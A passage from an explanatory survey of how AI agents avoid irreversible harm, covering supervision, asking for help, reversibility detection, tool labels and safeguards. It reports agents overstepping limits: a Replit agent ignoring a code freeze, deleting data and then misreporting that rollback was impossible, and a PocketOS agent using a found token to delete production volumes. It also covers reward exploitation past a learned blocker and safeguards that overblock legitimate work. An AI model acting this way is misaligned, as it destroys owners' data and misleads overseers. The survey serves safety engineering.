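| Cohen and colleagues | Any computable environment | A mentor who explores safely | Eventually matches the mentor from its current position |

### A person watching every step

In early experiments, a person supervised the agent constantly instead of waiting for it to ask for help. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent learn each of three Atari games for about four and a half hours. The person blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe, and the agent received a penalty for proposing it. The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate the person's decisions, and this "Blocker" took over the supervision.

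The researchers chose catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. In Pong, for instance, the agent's paddle must not enter an area near the bottom of the screen. Without supervision, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

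The Blocker had to stay in place permanently, because an agent that received large penalties but whose actions were not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the researchers attribute this to forgetting. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30 per cent.

They calculated the cost of supervision as follows:

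time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. But an agent that had already learned to avoid the forbidden area would try to enter it only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days. A safer agent therefore takes longer to supervise in this way, because the person spends nearly all the time watching harmless actions. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with dangers spread over many rooms, the researchers estimated at least a year of supervision.

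More recent work on robots has tried to reduce this labour. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second agent alongside the robot to decide when to intervene, what correction to make and when to hand back control. A person can still take over in an emergency, but someone has to be ready to notice one.

### Language models that decide when to ask

Many current agents are language models that can ask their user questions in plain language. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether these agents ask at the right time. They removed, obscured or contradicted three to five essential pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agents could ask for the information they needed, but they usually couldn't notice these problems until they had started work.

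The table shows how many database tasks four models solved within three attempts, and how many of the gaps they asked about.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% |

On the programming tasks, no model solved more than about a tenth when it had to ask for help. The models often made a confident assumption about what was missing and carried on. These were leading models in early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model by rewarding it for asking good questions. It then asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and databases.

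Their measure of good questions gives equal weight to finding the gaps and to avoiding irrelevant questions. An agent that finds four of five gaps but asks 50 questions scores 14.5 per cent. Equal weighting makes sense for ordinary work, but an agent that might destroy the only copy of the customer data should accept many unnecessary questions to avoid missing one that would prevent the loss.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, calculate how the threshold should depend on the stakes. An agent with a probability p of being right should ask if:

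p < 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of a mistake)

If a mistake is four times as bad as asking a question, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75 per cent sure. If losing the data is a million times as bad as asking, it should ask whenever it is less than 99.9999 per cent sure.

Eight language models had to make decisions such as whether to approve a loan, using an estimate of how accurate the prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini began to act more often than it asked for help at an accuracy of about 53 per cent, and GPT-5-nano at about 91 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B was so cautious that its estimated threshold was above 100 per cent. Neither the size of a model nor its family predicted its threshold. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in about two-thirds of the cases tested.

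After training on worked examples of the cost calculation, one small model made the right choice almost every time, even in a kind of task it had not trained on. But it relied on being given the accuracy of its prediction. Without that figure, it made one up and chose correctly only about 84 per cent of the time. Similarly, *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a bound on regret for a model that can defer to a stronger one, and that bound depends on how well the weaker model estimates its own chance of success.

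An agent can also be confident and wrong in an unfamiliar situation. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) uses a game in which the agent should collect a coin. During training the coin is always at the far right, and when it appears elsewhere, the agent ignores it and keeps running right. An agent that asks for help only when it is unsure what to do might not ask here. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm would ask, regardless of the agent's confidence, if it detected that the coin's new position made the state unfamiliar.

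### When the mentor is wrong

All these methods depend on the mentor, and mentors make mistakes. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent's risk stays close to the mentor's. If the administrator has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the data at each step, even an agent that copies the administrator perfectly has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through a million steps without destroying it. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes systems need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if there is none, it may be better not to use an agent at all.

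A mistake can also spread when an agent learns from it. In an earlier version of the Road Runner experiment, the agent discovered after 16 million frames that it could die in the top right corner without being blocked. Dying there let it repeat part of the first level and earn more points. Saunders and colleagues then checked the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker and found mistakes in their own labels. Correcting the labels took 20 minutes, and retraining with them reduced the death rate by a factor of 20. Reviewing the mentor's recorded answers may therefore be well worth the time, though the researchers found these errors only after the agent had exploited them.

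A more serious difficulty is that a mentor may not recognise a new danger. Cohen and colleagues argue that people avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not see the danger if an agent proposed one. Asking the mentor to choose an action is therefore safer than asking them to approve the agent's choice. For example, the administrator might add storage if asked what to do about a full disk, but might approve an unfamiliar clean-up command without realising that it deletes customer data. The disadvantage is that the agent cannot use the mentor to check its own new ideas, even good ones.

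People may also approve requests out of habit, as they may with any tool that asks them to confirm actions. The theorems of Plaut and colleagues and of Kosoy do not cover this, because they assume that the mentor's policy stays the same however many questions the agent asks. In the Pong experiment, a person checking every action of a trained agent would have to approve about 100,000 actions for each one they needed to reject. Asking only in unfamiliar states should make more of the questions worth reading, and it is harder to choose an action without thinking than to approve one.

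Giving people more time to answer each request could also help. Saunders and colleagues suggest that in some environments the agent could hold back an unfamiliar action until a person has examined it. The maintenance agent could postpone a deletion until the administrator arrives in the morning, as long as the disk does not fill up overnight.

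## Can an agent tell in advance which actions cannot be undone?

The maintenance agent has to recognise a risky deletion before it can hold it back until the morning. If nobody has defined danger, one warning sign is that the action can't be undone. Agents can learn to spot many irreversible actions from experience, and people can label the tools that agents use. But what an agent has learned may not apply in unfamiliar states, and a label can be wrong because an action that is reversible on one system may be irreversible on another.

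### Why irreversibility is a useful warning

An agent can only walk into a trap by taking an irreversible action, so if it took only reversible ones, it would never walk into a trap, even one nobody had thought of. It could still end up in one by waiting, for instance if a full disk corrupted the data overnight.

Irreversible acts can be harmless, like deleting temporary files, and an agent that refused all irreversible acts could hardly work. Reversible acts can also do harm before anyone reverses them. If an agent opens a customer database to the internet, one command closes it again, but a stranger may already have copied the data. A patient may die during an hour's outage at a hospital, even though the computers come back afterwards.

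Recognising irreversibility is also hard without a model. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* points out that recognising it requires a working knowledge of the environment's physics, which an ordinary reinforcement learner does not have. The learned methods are meant to make up for this missing knowledge using the agent's experience.

### Learning from the order of events

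A whole glass comes before its shards, never after them. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues use this kind of regularity in *There Is No Turning Back* (2021). Their method needs no rewards and no labels:

1. Record the agent's runs.
2. Pick pairs of states that occurred close together in the same run, and shuffle each pair.
3. Train a neural network to predict which state came first.
4. If the network is nearly certain that the state before an action always precedes the state after it, treat the action as irreversible.

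Suppose the maintenance agent's records contain 100 pairs of "service running" and "service stopped", and "stopped" came first in 48 of them. They also contain 100 pairs of "log present" and "log deleted", and "deleted" never came first. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the agent treats stopping the service as reversible and deleting the log as irreversible.

An agent can use this estimate as a penalty while it explores, or as a filter that rejects actions whose estimate falls below a threshold. In one test, the filter kept a pole balanced on a moving cart for 50,000 steps, even though the underlying policy chose actions at random. The filter needed a suitable threshold, and the network had first learned from recorded runs in which the pole fell over. In another test, agents learned to avoid stepping on grass that would never recover.

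The estimate depends on how the agent behaved in the recorded runs. If it never restored a backup, every deletion looks irreversible, even if a restore command exists. Mistaking an irreversible action for a reversible one is more dangerous. If the agent's description of the server lists only volume names, deleting volume B and creating an empty volume with the same name appears to restore the earlier state, so the deletion looks reversible. The network can also only extrapolate in states unlike any in the records.

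*Learning to Undo* (2025) identifies further weaknesses. The method compares only states within a fixed window of time, so it may miss a way back that takes longer. For example, deleting a file looks irreversible if the window is one hour and restoring the backup takes six. The method also uses a single threshold for all states and actions, which needs retuning for each environment. *Learning to Undo* keeps a running estimate of how often the agent returns within K steps, and adds a rollback operation for undoing mistakes. But an environment that can roll back any step effectively gives the agent a model.

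### Learning the way back

An agent can also practise returning. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train two policies together. A forward policy works on the task, and a reset policy learns to bring the agent back to its starting state. Before the forward policy acts, the reset policy's value function has to approve the action:

allow action a in state s if Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

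If the reset policy earns 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, Q_reset is the estimated probability of getting back. With Q_min at 0.4, the agent would not take an action that left it a 10 per cent chance of returning, and the reset policy would take it back to the start instead. As the reset policy improves, actions further from the start meet the threshold, so the agent can explore more. If the reset policy repeatedly fails to return, the agent requests a manual reset.

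This resembles Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement of a set chance of returning, but the agent learns the chance from experience instead of calculating it from a belief about the environment. Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method in simulation. In a small grid with states the agent could not leave, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78 per cent without making the task take longer to solve. A robot arm learned to push a puck as well as an ordinary learner did, with half as many manual resets. A running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets as the ordinary learner and ended up with a higher reward.

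Those remaining resets matter on a live system. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. If the agent deletes the only copy of the customer data, no reset will bring it back. Their method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, whether the robot has broken a wine glass or pushed a block out of reach.

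To deal with unfamiliar states, they train an ensemble of value functions, which may disagree where data is scarce. The agent can turn back if any member's estimate falls below a threshold, Q_min. In the grid, this pessimistic rule kept the agent from solving the task when Q_min was high, much as a pessimistic shield can block actions it has no data on.

The agent must also be able to tell whether it has returned to the earlier state. A simulator can compare the two states exactly. On a server, the service may be running again even though a table is missing from the database.

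An agent may not notice that it is stuck. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses labels from a person to train a classifier that detects irreversible states. The method needs fewer labels because once a run enters an irreversible state, every later state is also irreversible until someone resets the environment. To find where a run of 1,000 steps became irreversible, a person can check the middle state, discard the half that cannot contain the transition, and repeat, which takes about ten checks. The classifier can then warn the agent about similar states, but someone has to find the first examples after an agent has already become stuck.

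### Penalising lost options

Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, describes a robot that breaks a vase while carrying boxes, although it could easily have gone around. Nobody had told the robot that the vase mattered. A penalty for losing access to other states could discourage the collision, because the robot can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define such a penalty:

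penalty = average over all states x of max(0, R(baseline, x) − R(current, x))

In its simplest form, R(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 otherwise. The baseline is a comparison state, such as the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing.

Suppose three facts describe the server: whether the service is running, whether the temporary files exist and whether the customer data exists. These give eight states, and the agent can reach all of them at the start. Stopping the service incurs no penalty because all eight remain reachable. Deleting the customer data puts four states out of reach, for a penalty of 4/8, or 0.5. Deleting the temporary files incurs the same penalty because it also puts four states out of reach, and the formula counts lost states without weighting them by importance.

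The choice of baseline can create odd incentives. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who will eat it. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to take the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. A maintenance agent with the same penalty might block a nightly job that deletes expired records.

Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted causes a different problem. In another environment, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so a penalty for departing from that world gives the agent a reason to put the vase back after collecting its reward. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step, which avoids both incentives in their tests.

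Doing nothing is not always a sensible baseline. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Krakovna asks whether it can work for a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. Similarly, if a full disk is about to corrupt customer data, an action that destroys the data leaves the agent with no fewer options than waiting would.

The calculation also grows quickly. According to *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), a straightforward estimate of reachability takes work proportional to the square of the number of states. A server described by thirty yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible states, and so about 10¹⁸ pairs of them. An agent that estimates reachability from its own experience also cannot count the loss of a state that it does not know exists.

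*Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks* describes a later method that rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, ignoring tasks that would have become impossible anyway. In small grids, it prevented side effects better than a penalty on irreversible actions. It could also tell the two deletions on the server apart if more of the future tasks needed the customer data than the temporary files, but someone would have to choose a suitable set of tasks.

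### Labels for software tools

A language model that works on a server usually acts by calling software tools, each with a name and a description. People can therefore judge in advance whether a tool's effects are reversible, and the agent doesn't have to learn this by trial and error. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
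| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a log |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Booking a server that the agent can cancel for a fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Revoking a colleague's access |
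| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Sending customer data to an outsider |

By default, the program requires approval before any action in classes R2 to R4. It assigns R4 to any tool that has neither a label nor a trusted description, so that an unfamiliar tool is not treated as harmless. The class can also depend on what the agent uses the tool to do.

Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 of the tools in category R0 and judged 115 of the other 203 to be irreversible.

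The protocol already lets developers mark tools, for example as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi translated these marks into their own classes and compared them with the registry for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools, or about a quarter. The developers' marks implied a higher class for 85 of these and a lower one for 33. Ten tools classed as irreversible in the registry were marked read-only, which would let an agent use them without approval.

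It is unclear which labels are right. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the registry with AI assistance. Sufi was the only reviewer and rated 148 tools, 139 of them by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry, and 67 were higher. Of the 31 tools listed as restorable in the registry, only one kept that class. Some of the 118 differences may therefore well be due to errors in the registry.

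The classes did not reduce the number of interruptions either. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of an agent at work. In 1,209 runs without an attack, their program would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times for a simple rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. In another 29 runs, an attacker had tricked the agent into a harmful action. Their program would have asked for approval of that action in all 29, and the simple rule in 18. The whole difference came from treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data.

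Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four similar classes to study a different problem, what happens when a user changes their mind while the agent is working. If the agent has sent a proposal for an indoor dinner and the user now wants a barbecue, it can send a correction, though with some downside. If it has made a final payment, it may be unable to meet the new request. Zhai and colleagues argue that no planning algorithm can remove these problems after the fact. The remedy is to change the tools or leave irreversible steps until late in the task.

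Their agent goes back only as far as the earliest action that conflicts with the new request. With simulated tools, it discarded an average of 0.8 completed actions per run, compared with 11.4 for an agent that started over. A language model gave the results similar scores, 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5. But every tool came with its class, so the experiment did not test whether an agent can recognise an irreversible action.

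Their label for the safest class of actions, "idempotent", can also mislead. They mean actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, but their formula only requires that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a volume satisfies the formula too, since a second deletion has no further effect.

### Deriving a way back before acting

A class does not specify how to recover. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, require a candidate recovery sequence before they let an agent act. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down which other tool can undo it and under what conditions. When the agent proposes an action, POLAR looks for steps that would reverse it and scores each one:

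- An exact inverse scores w, the curator's confidence in the rule, which is at most 1.
- An inverse that works only under a certain condition scores w if the condition holds, and 0 otherwise.
- An action that compensates for the effect at some loss scores w × (1 − loss).
- An irreversible change or an effect on the outside world scores 0.

The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. Suppose the maintenance agent plans to detach a volume and book a larger server. Reattaching the volume scores 1. Cancelling the booking incurs a fee. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, it scores 0.855, so POLAR allows the plan. If the agent also planned to email a customer, the score would fall to 0.

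Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with six language models. Average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. The table shows four of the models:

| Model | Airline, unguarded | Airline, POLAR | Shop, unguarded | Shop, POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 | 0.473 | 0.047 | 0.076 |
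| Qwen3 8B | 0.351 | 0.462 | 0.213 | 0.113 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.527 | 0.453 | 0.455 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.660 | 0.541 | 0.383 | 0.173 |

The weaker models improved on the airline tasks, while the stronger ones got worse on both the airline and shop tasks. In the shop tasks, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers can legitimately request.

The gains may not come from the recovery sequences at all. In a separate test on the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues let POLAR accept only exact inverses. The airline's rules contain none, so POLAR refused almost every change. Qwen3 8B's reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. A weak agent may do better just because something stops it from making changes. The experiments measured completed tasks and did not check whether the 1,745 blocked decisions would have done harm.

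POLAR does not run or simulate the recovery sequence, so the sequence is only as reliable as the rules it is based on. A curator might record that "create volume" undoes "delete volume" and forget that the new volume is empty. POLAR would then approve deleting the customer data and give a reason for its approval.

### Why the same action can be reversible or irreversible

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. By these criteria, the deletion of a storage volume has no fixed class:

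| Situation | Can the agent undo the deletion? | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Complete snapshot, and the agent may restore it | Yes | R1 |
| Complete snapshot, but only the administrator may restore it | Only with help | R3 |
| Snapshot from yesterday | All but today's changes | R2 if the company accepts the loss, otherwise R4 |
| No copy | No | R4 |

Publishing the volume's contents would be R4 in every row, because a snapshot cannot make outsiders forget what they have read.

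The agent may not know which row applies. It might see a snapshot in a list without knowing whether the snapshot is complete or whether it has permission to restore it. Whether an action can be undone can also depend on the software. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened a browser tab containing unsaved text in a simple form, Chromium and Firefox restored the text but Safari did not.

An action can also become harder to undo as other people keep working. In one test, an agent edited a file, and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the agent's snapshot brought back the original file exactly but erased the colleague's work. Similarly, when an agent created a database table and someone else added a row, deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also deleted the row. A check that only compared the result with the starting point would not have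 detected either loss.

Merging the file's versions removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both had changed the same line, the merging program did not change the file, so the agent's mistake remained until a person could decide what to keep.

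## What happens when agents act on live systems, and which protections apply?

Software agents have deleted live databases in at least three well-documented cases. Each time, the owners eventually recovered their data because a usable copy had survived. The agents were already trained language models, so they were not exploring to improve a policy. But they had no accurate model of the system, and a single wrong command was enough to delete the data. Ordinary engineering measures can prevent such losses or make them recoverable, though each requires someone to know something about the system beforehand.

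### Replit: a prohibition that nothing enforced

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of the business-software community SaaStr was building an app with the agent from Replit, an online programming service. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent had been making changes during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the program, despite eleven warnings in capital letters.

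The app used one database for both development and live data, although SaaStr had assumed there were two. The agent therefore had permission to change live records whenever it worked on the app. Replit also had no way to enforce a freeze. The warnings might influence what the agent chose to do, but there was no shield to block an unsafe action before it reached the database.

SaaStr writes that the agent "panicked" when its database queries returned nothing. The empty results may have contributed to the deletion, but nobody observed a motive. Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, though it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. He recovered the data anyway, as Fortune (2025) reported, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, told users that a one-click restore was available, according to The Stack. An agent that wrongly believes a deletion is final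 would be more careful before deleting, but afterwards it can persuade the owner to give up on data that still exists.

### PocketOS: a staging area that was not isolated

An AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to founder Jer Crane's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

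To do this, it used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know the token could also delete volumes. One nine-second request deleted the production database and the backups Railway kept in the same volume.

The request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so nothing in it showed whether the volume belonged to staging or production. PocketOS's agent could have asked Crane which it was, but didn't. The maintenance agent has the same difficulty telling its two volumes apart.

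Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token covered everything in the account. Railway offered narrower ones, but its set-up process did not make clear which to choose. Railway's website delayed every volume deletion by 48 hours, but deletions requested by a program took effect at once. In a forum thread called *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained this difference to another customer, whose volume had disappeared eleven days before PocketOS's.

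Crane first restored a three-month-old backup. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data. Railway later recovered it, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reported the recovery. PocketOS's customers had already suffered the disruption by the time the data was restored.

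When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This answer, which Crane calls a confession, is not evidence of why the agent acted; the request and the token are better evidence. A language model composes such an answer afterwards from the conversation, and it can produce a plausible apology whatever caused the action.

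One of the rules it quoted forbade destructive commands in Git, a program for tracking versions of files. The deletion was a web request, so even a filter that strictly enforced the rule would have allowed it.

### DataTalks.Club: a command that looked harmless

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev describes how, on 26 February 2026, he lost the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data engineering. He was moving a different website to Amazon Web Services (AWS) with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Both used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and records everything it manages in a state file.

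The agent had advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform. Grigorev combined them to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month. The deletion then happened in five steps:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform found no list, treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create duplicates.
2. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
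3. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two. The agent unpacked it over the current one, which he did not notice.
4. The agent announced that it would run "terraform destroy", since Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev thought this was logical and did not stop it.
5. Terraform removed what was on the old list, including the live database, the network and the load balancers.

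The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and scores, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. The deletion also removed the automatic snapshots. AWS staff found another snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to the set-up mistake on the new computer. Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent.

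In this case the agent said what it was about to do, and a person who teaches Terraform let it go ahead. He judged the command by its name, but its effect depended on the state file, which had just changed. With the newer state file, the same command would have removed only the duplicates.

Three incidents cannot show how often agents cause such damage, because the accounts do not include how many commands other agents ran safely. Field data are also scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review from November, found that the evidence for recommended practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. It found only one study of production use for agent applications, which are distinct from agents that operate cloud systems.

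### Limiting what the agent is able to do

A narrow credential works like a simple shield. The agent can propose any action, but the server rejects those the credential does not cover. Railway customers can create a token for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and can restrict a project token to one environment. PocketOS's agent could not have deleted a production volume if it had had access only to a staging token. Crane wants tokens that also limit the type of action, so that a token made for web addresses could not delete anything.

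Whoever issues the credential has to know what the task requires, but does not have to foresee every way the agent could cause harm. That is an advantage over a list of forbidden commands, which fails as soon as the agent finds another way to do the same thing. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev similarly puts access boundaries ahead of blocking every dangerous command.

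A narrow credential offers little protection if the agent can find a broader one. PocketOS's agent searched for a token and found one in a file. Railway now recommends a connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens and stores none on the user's computer. Abdelwahab adds that the connection offers only a fixed set of tools. An agent could still delete the wrong volume if one of those tools deletes volumes, so Abdelwahab's claim that it cannot "go rogue" is too strong.

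*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes a stricter design for agents that repair online services. The planning agent can express only seven kinds of repair, and faults that need any other kind have to wait for a person. A small checking program examines each proposal for its scope and for conflicts with other repairs. If it rejects a proposal, it returns the reason, and the agent has up to three attempts. A second agent then reviews the accepted plan. For safety, the design relies on engineers choosing the seven actions and the checks correctly, rather than on either agent's judgement.

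Permissions can also spread when one agent starts another. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that passes an agent's permissions into every tool it uses. When an agent starts a helper, the helper never receives more authority than the agent has. A malicious instruction hidden in a document can change what the agent requests, but not what the system lets it do. The researchers wrote L3M in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved several such properties of the program's own checks. The proofs cannot show that the original permissions were well chosen.

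### Working on a copy

Replit responded to the deletion by separating development from production. Its documentation now states that the agent cannot modify the production database. But when the user publishes a new version of the app, Replit copies any structural changes from the development database to the production one, including deleted columns and tables. An agent that deletes a column during development could therefore still cause the loss of production data, and the user's last chance to prevent it would be when deciding whether to publish.

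Copies can be quick and cheap to make. Neon, which supplies databases for Replit's apps, describes creating a "branch" that starts from the database as it was at a chosen moment, without duplicating all the data. Anything the app writes to the branch stays out of production. An agent could therefore use the branch as a model of the database, deleting a table to see the app fail and then discarding the branch.

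The model covers only what has been copied. A branch does not include the payment processor or the email service, so if the test app still holds the live payment key, a test can charge a real customer. The engineers therefore need to know every route from the copy to the live system. At PocketOS, the engineers had overlooked the route the token provided.

Isolation can limit the damage an agent does without making the agent more competent. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) tested agents that configure computer networks shared by several customers. Interfaces that handled more of the technical detail made the agent more successful and cheaper to run, but did not change how often it harmed other customers' networks. Giving each customer a separate routing table did protect them, because a mistake in one table could not spread to another. This was a small pilot, with 20 runs per interface on the simplest task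 and as few as four on the others.

### Keeping backups out of reach and delaying deletion

At both PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the command that destroyed the database also removed the recent backups the customer could see. The data survived in copies the hosting companies held separately. A backup protects against an agent only if the agent has no way to delete it.

Grigorev now keeps some backups that Terraform does not manage, in storage that retains earlier versions of deleted files. He also tests his backups, which he had not fully done before. AWS makes a backup at 2 a.m. each night, and about an hour later a program builds a new database from it, counts the rows in a table to check that the database works, then shuts it down and keeps it as a spare. This confirms that the backup can be restored, but a row count would not detect wrong values that an agent had written to those rows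 the day before.

A nightly backup also misses everything written since it was made. Grigorev's database disappeared at about 11 p.m., about 21 hours after the last scheduled backup. A restore may also cover less than the user expects. According to Replit's description, its rollback feature restores the program but leaves the database unchanged by default. Restoring the production database takes a separate procedure.

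After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs. Unusually for a protection, the delay doesn't require anyone to know beforehand which volume matters.

Suppose the maintenance agent deletes volume A, which turns out to hold the customer data. Customers see errors within the hour, the administrator restores A, and the agent deletes B instead. Because A can be restored, deleting it is now a survivable mistake rather than a trap, and the agent needs to make it only once to learn which volume to keep. Customers still face an hour of errors, and the company waits two more days for the free space unless it stores deleted volumes elsewhere.

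Someone has to notice the loss before the delay runs out. If the company needs the data only for its monthly invoices, 48 hours may be too short. The same kind of lag makes delayed harm hard to learn from.

The delay also covers only the kind of deletion it was built for. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer had run a command inside the database that deletes a group of tables and everything that depends on them, and asked for the same recovery PocketOS had received. Someone replied that the two cases were very different, because PocketOS's agent had deleted the whole volume and Railway keeps a snapshot for such events. Overwriting every record with zeros would not count as deleting a volume either.

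Many services also offer deletion protection, a setting that blocks deletion until someone turns it off. Grigorev enabled it in both Terraform and AWS. It prevents accidents like his, but he notes that anyone can still remove it with an explicit command. An agent with permission to change settings could therefore remove it too.

### Undoing repairs that make things worse

Databases have long grouped changes into transactions, which either succeed as a whole or leave no trace. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, apply this idea to agents that repair cloud systems without human help. Two of the agents, which detect and diagnose faults, can only read. A third carries out repairs, and a fourth undoes them. STRATUS measures how badly the system is doing with a single number:

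severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete crash has infinite severity. Each repair is a transaction of at most 20 commands:

1. Record the present state and its severity.
2. Run the commands.
3. Measure the severity again.
4. Keep the changes if the severity is no higher than before. Otherwise, undo them all.

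Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with examples such as these:

| Repair | Severity before | Partway through | At the end | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a machine | 12 | 18 | 9 | Keep |
| Install a faulty software version | 15 | 24 | 30 | Undo, which returns it to 15 |

The STRATUS paper proves that the severity between transactions never rises above its level when the agents first detected the fault. This holds because reading changes nothing, a repair that STRATUS keeps does not raise the severity, and undoing a repair restores the earlier state. The proof assumes that the undo is exact and that only one agent makes changes at a time.

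The guarantee doesn't cover what happens during a transaction. Chen and colleagues treat the intermediate states as hidden because the other agents don't see them, but customers are still using the system. In the second example, customers would experience a severity of 24 and then 30 before the undo.

The severity score may also miss a serious loss, such as the deletion of the last backup, which sets off no alert and breaks no service commitment. STRATUS therefore needs its other rule, which forbids any action without a corresponding undo. STRATUS replaces some destructive actions with recoverable ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. For most changes, it saves the earlier states of the affected components on a stack and restores them in reverse order if the repair fails.

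Before the agent starts, engineers must know how to reverse every action it is permitted to take. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changes to data inside applications and effects on outside systems are difficult to undo perfectly, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

They tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud failures, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table compares the full system with two reduced versions:

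| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
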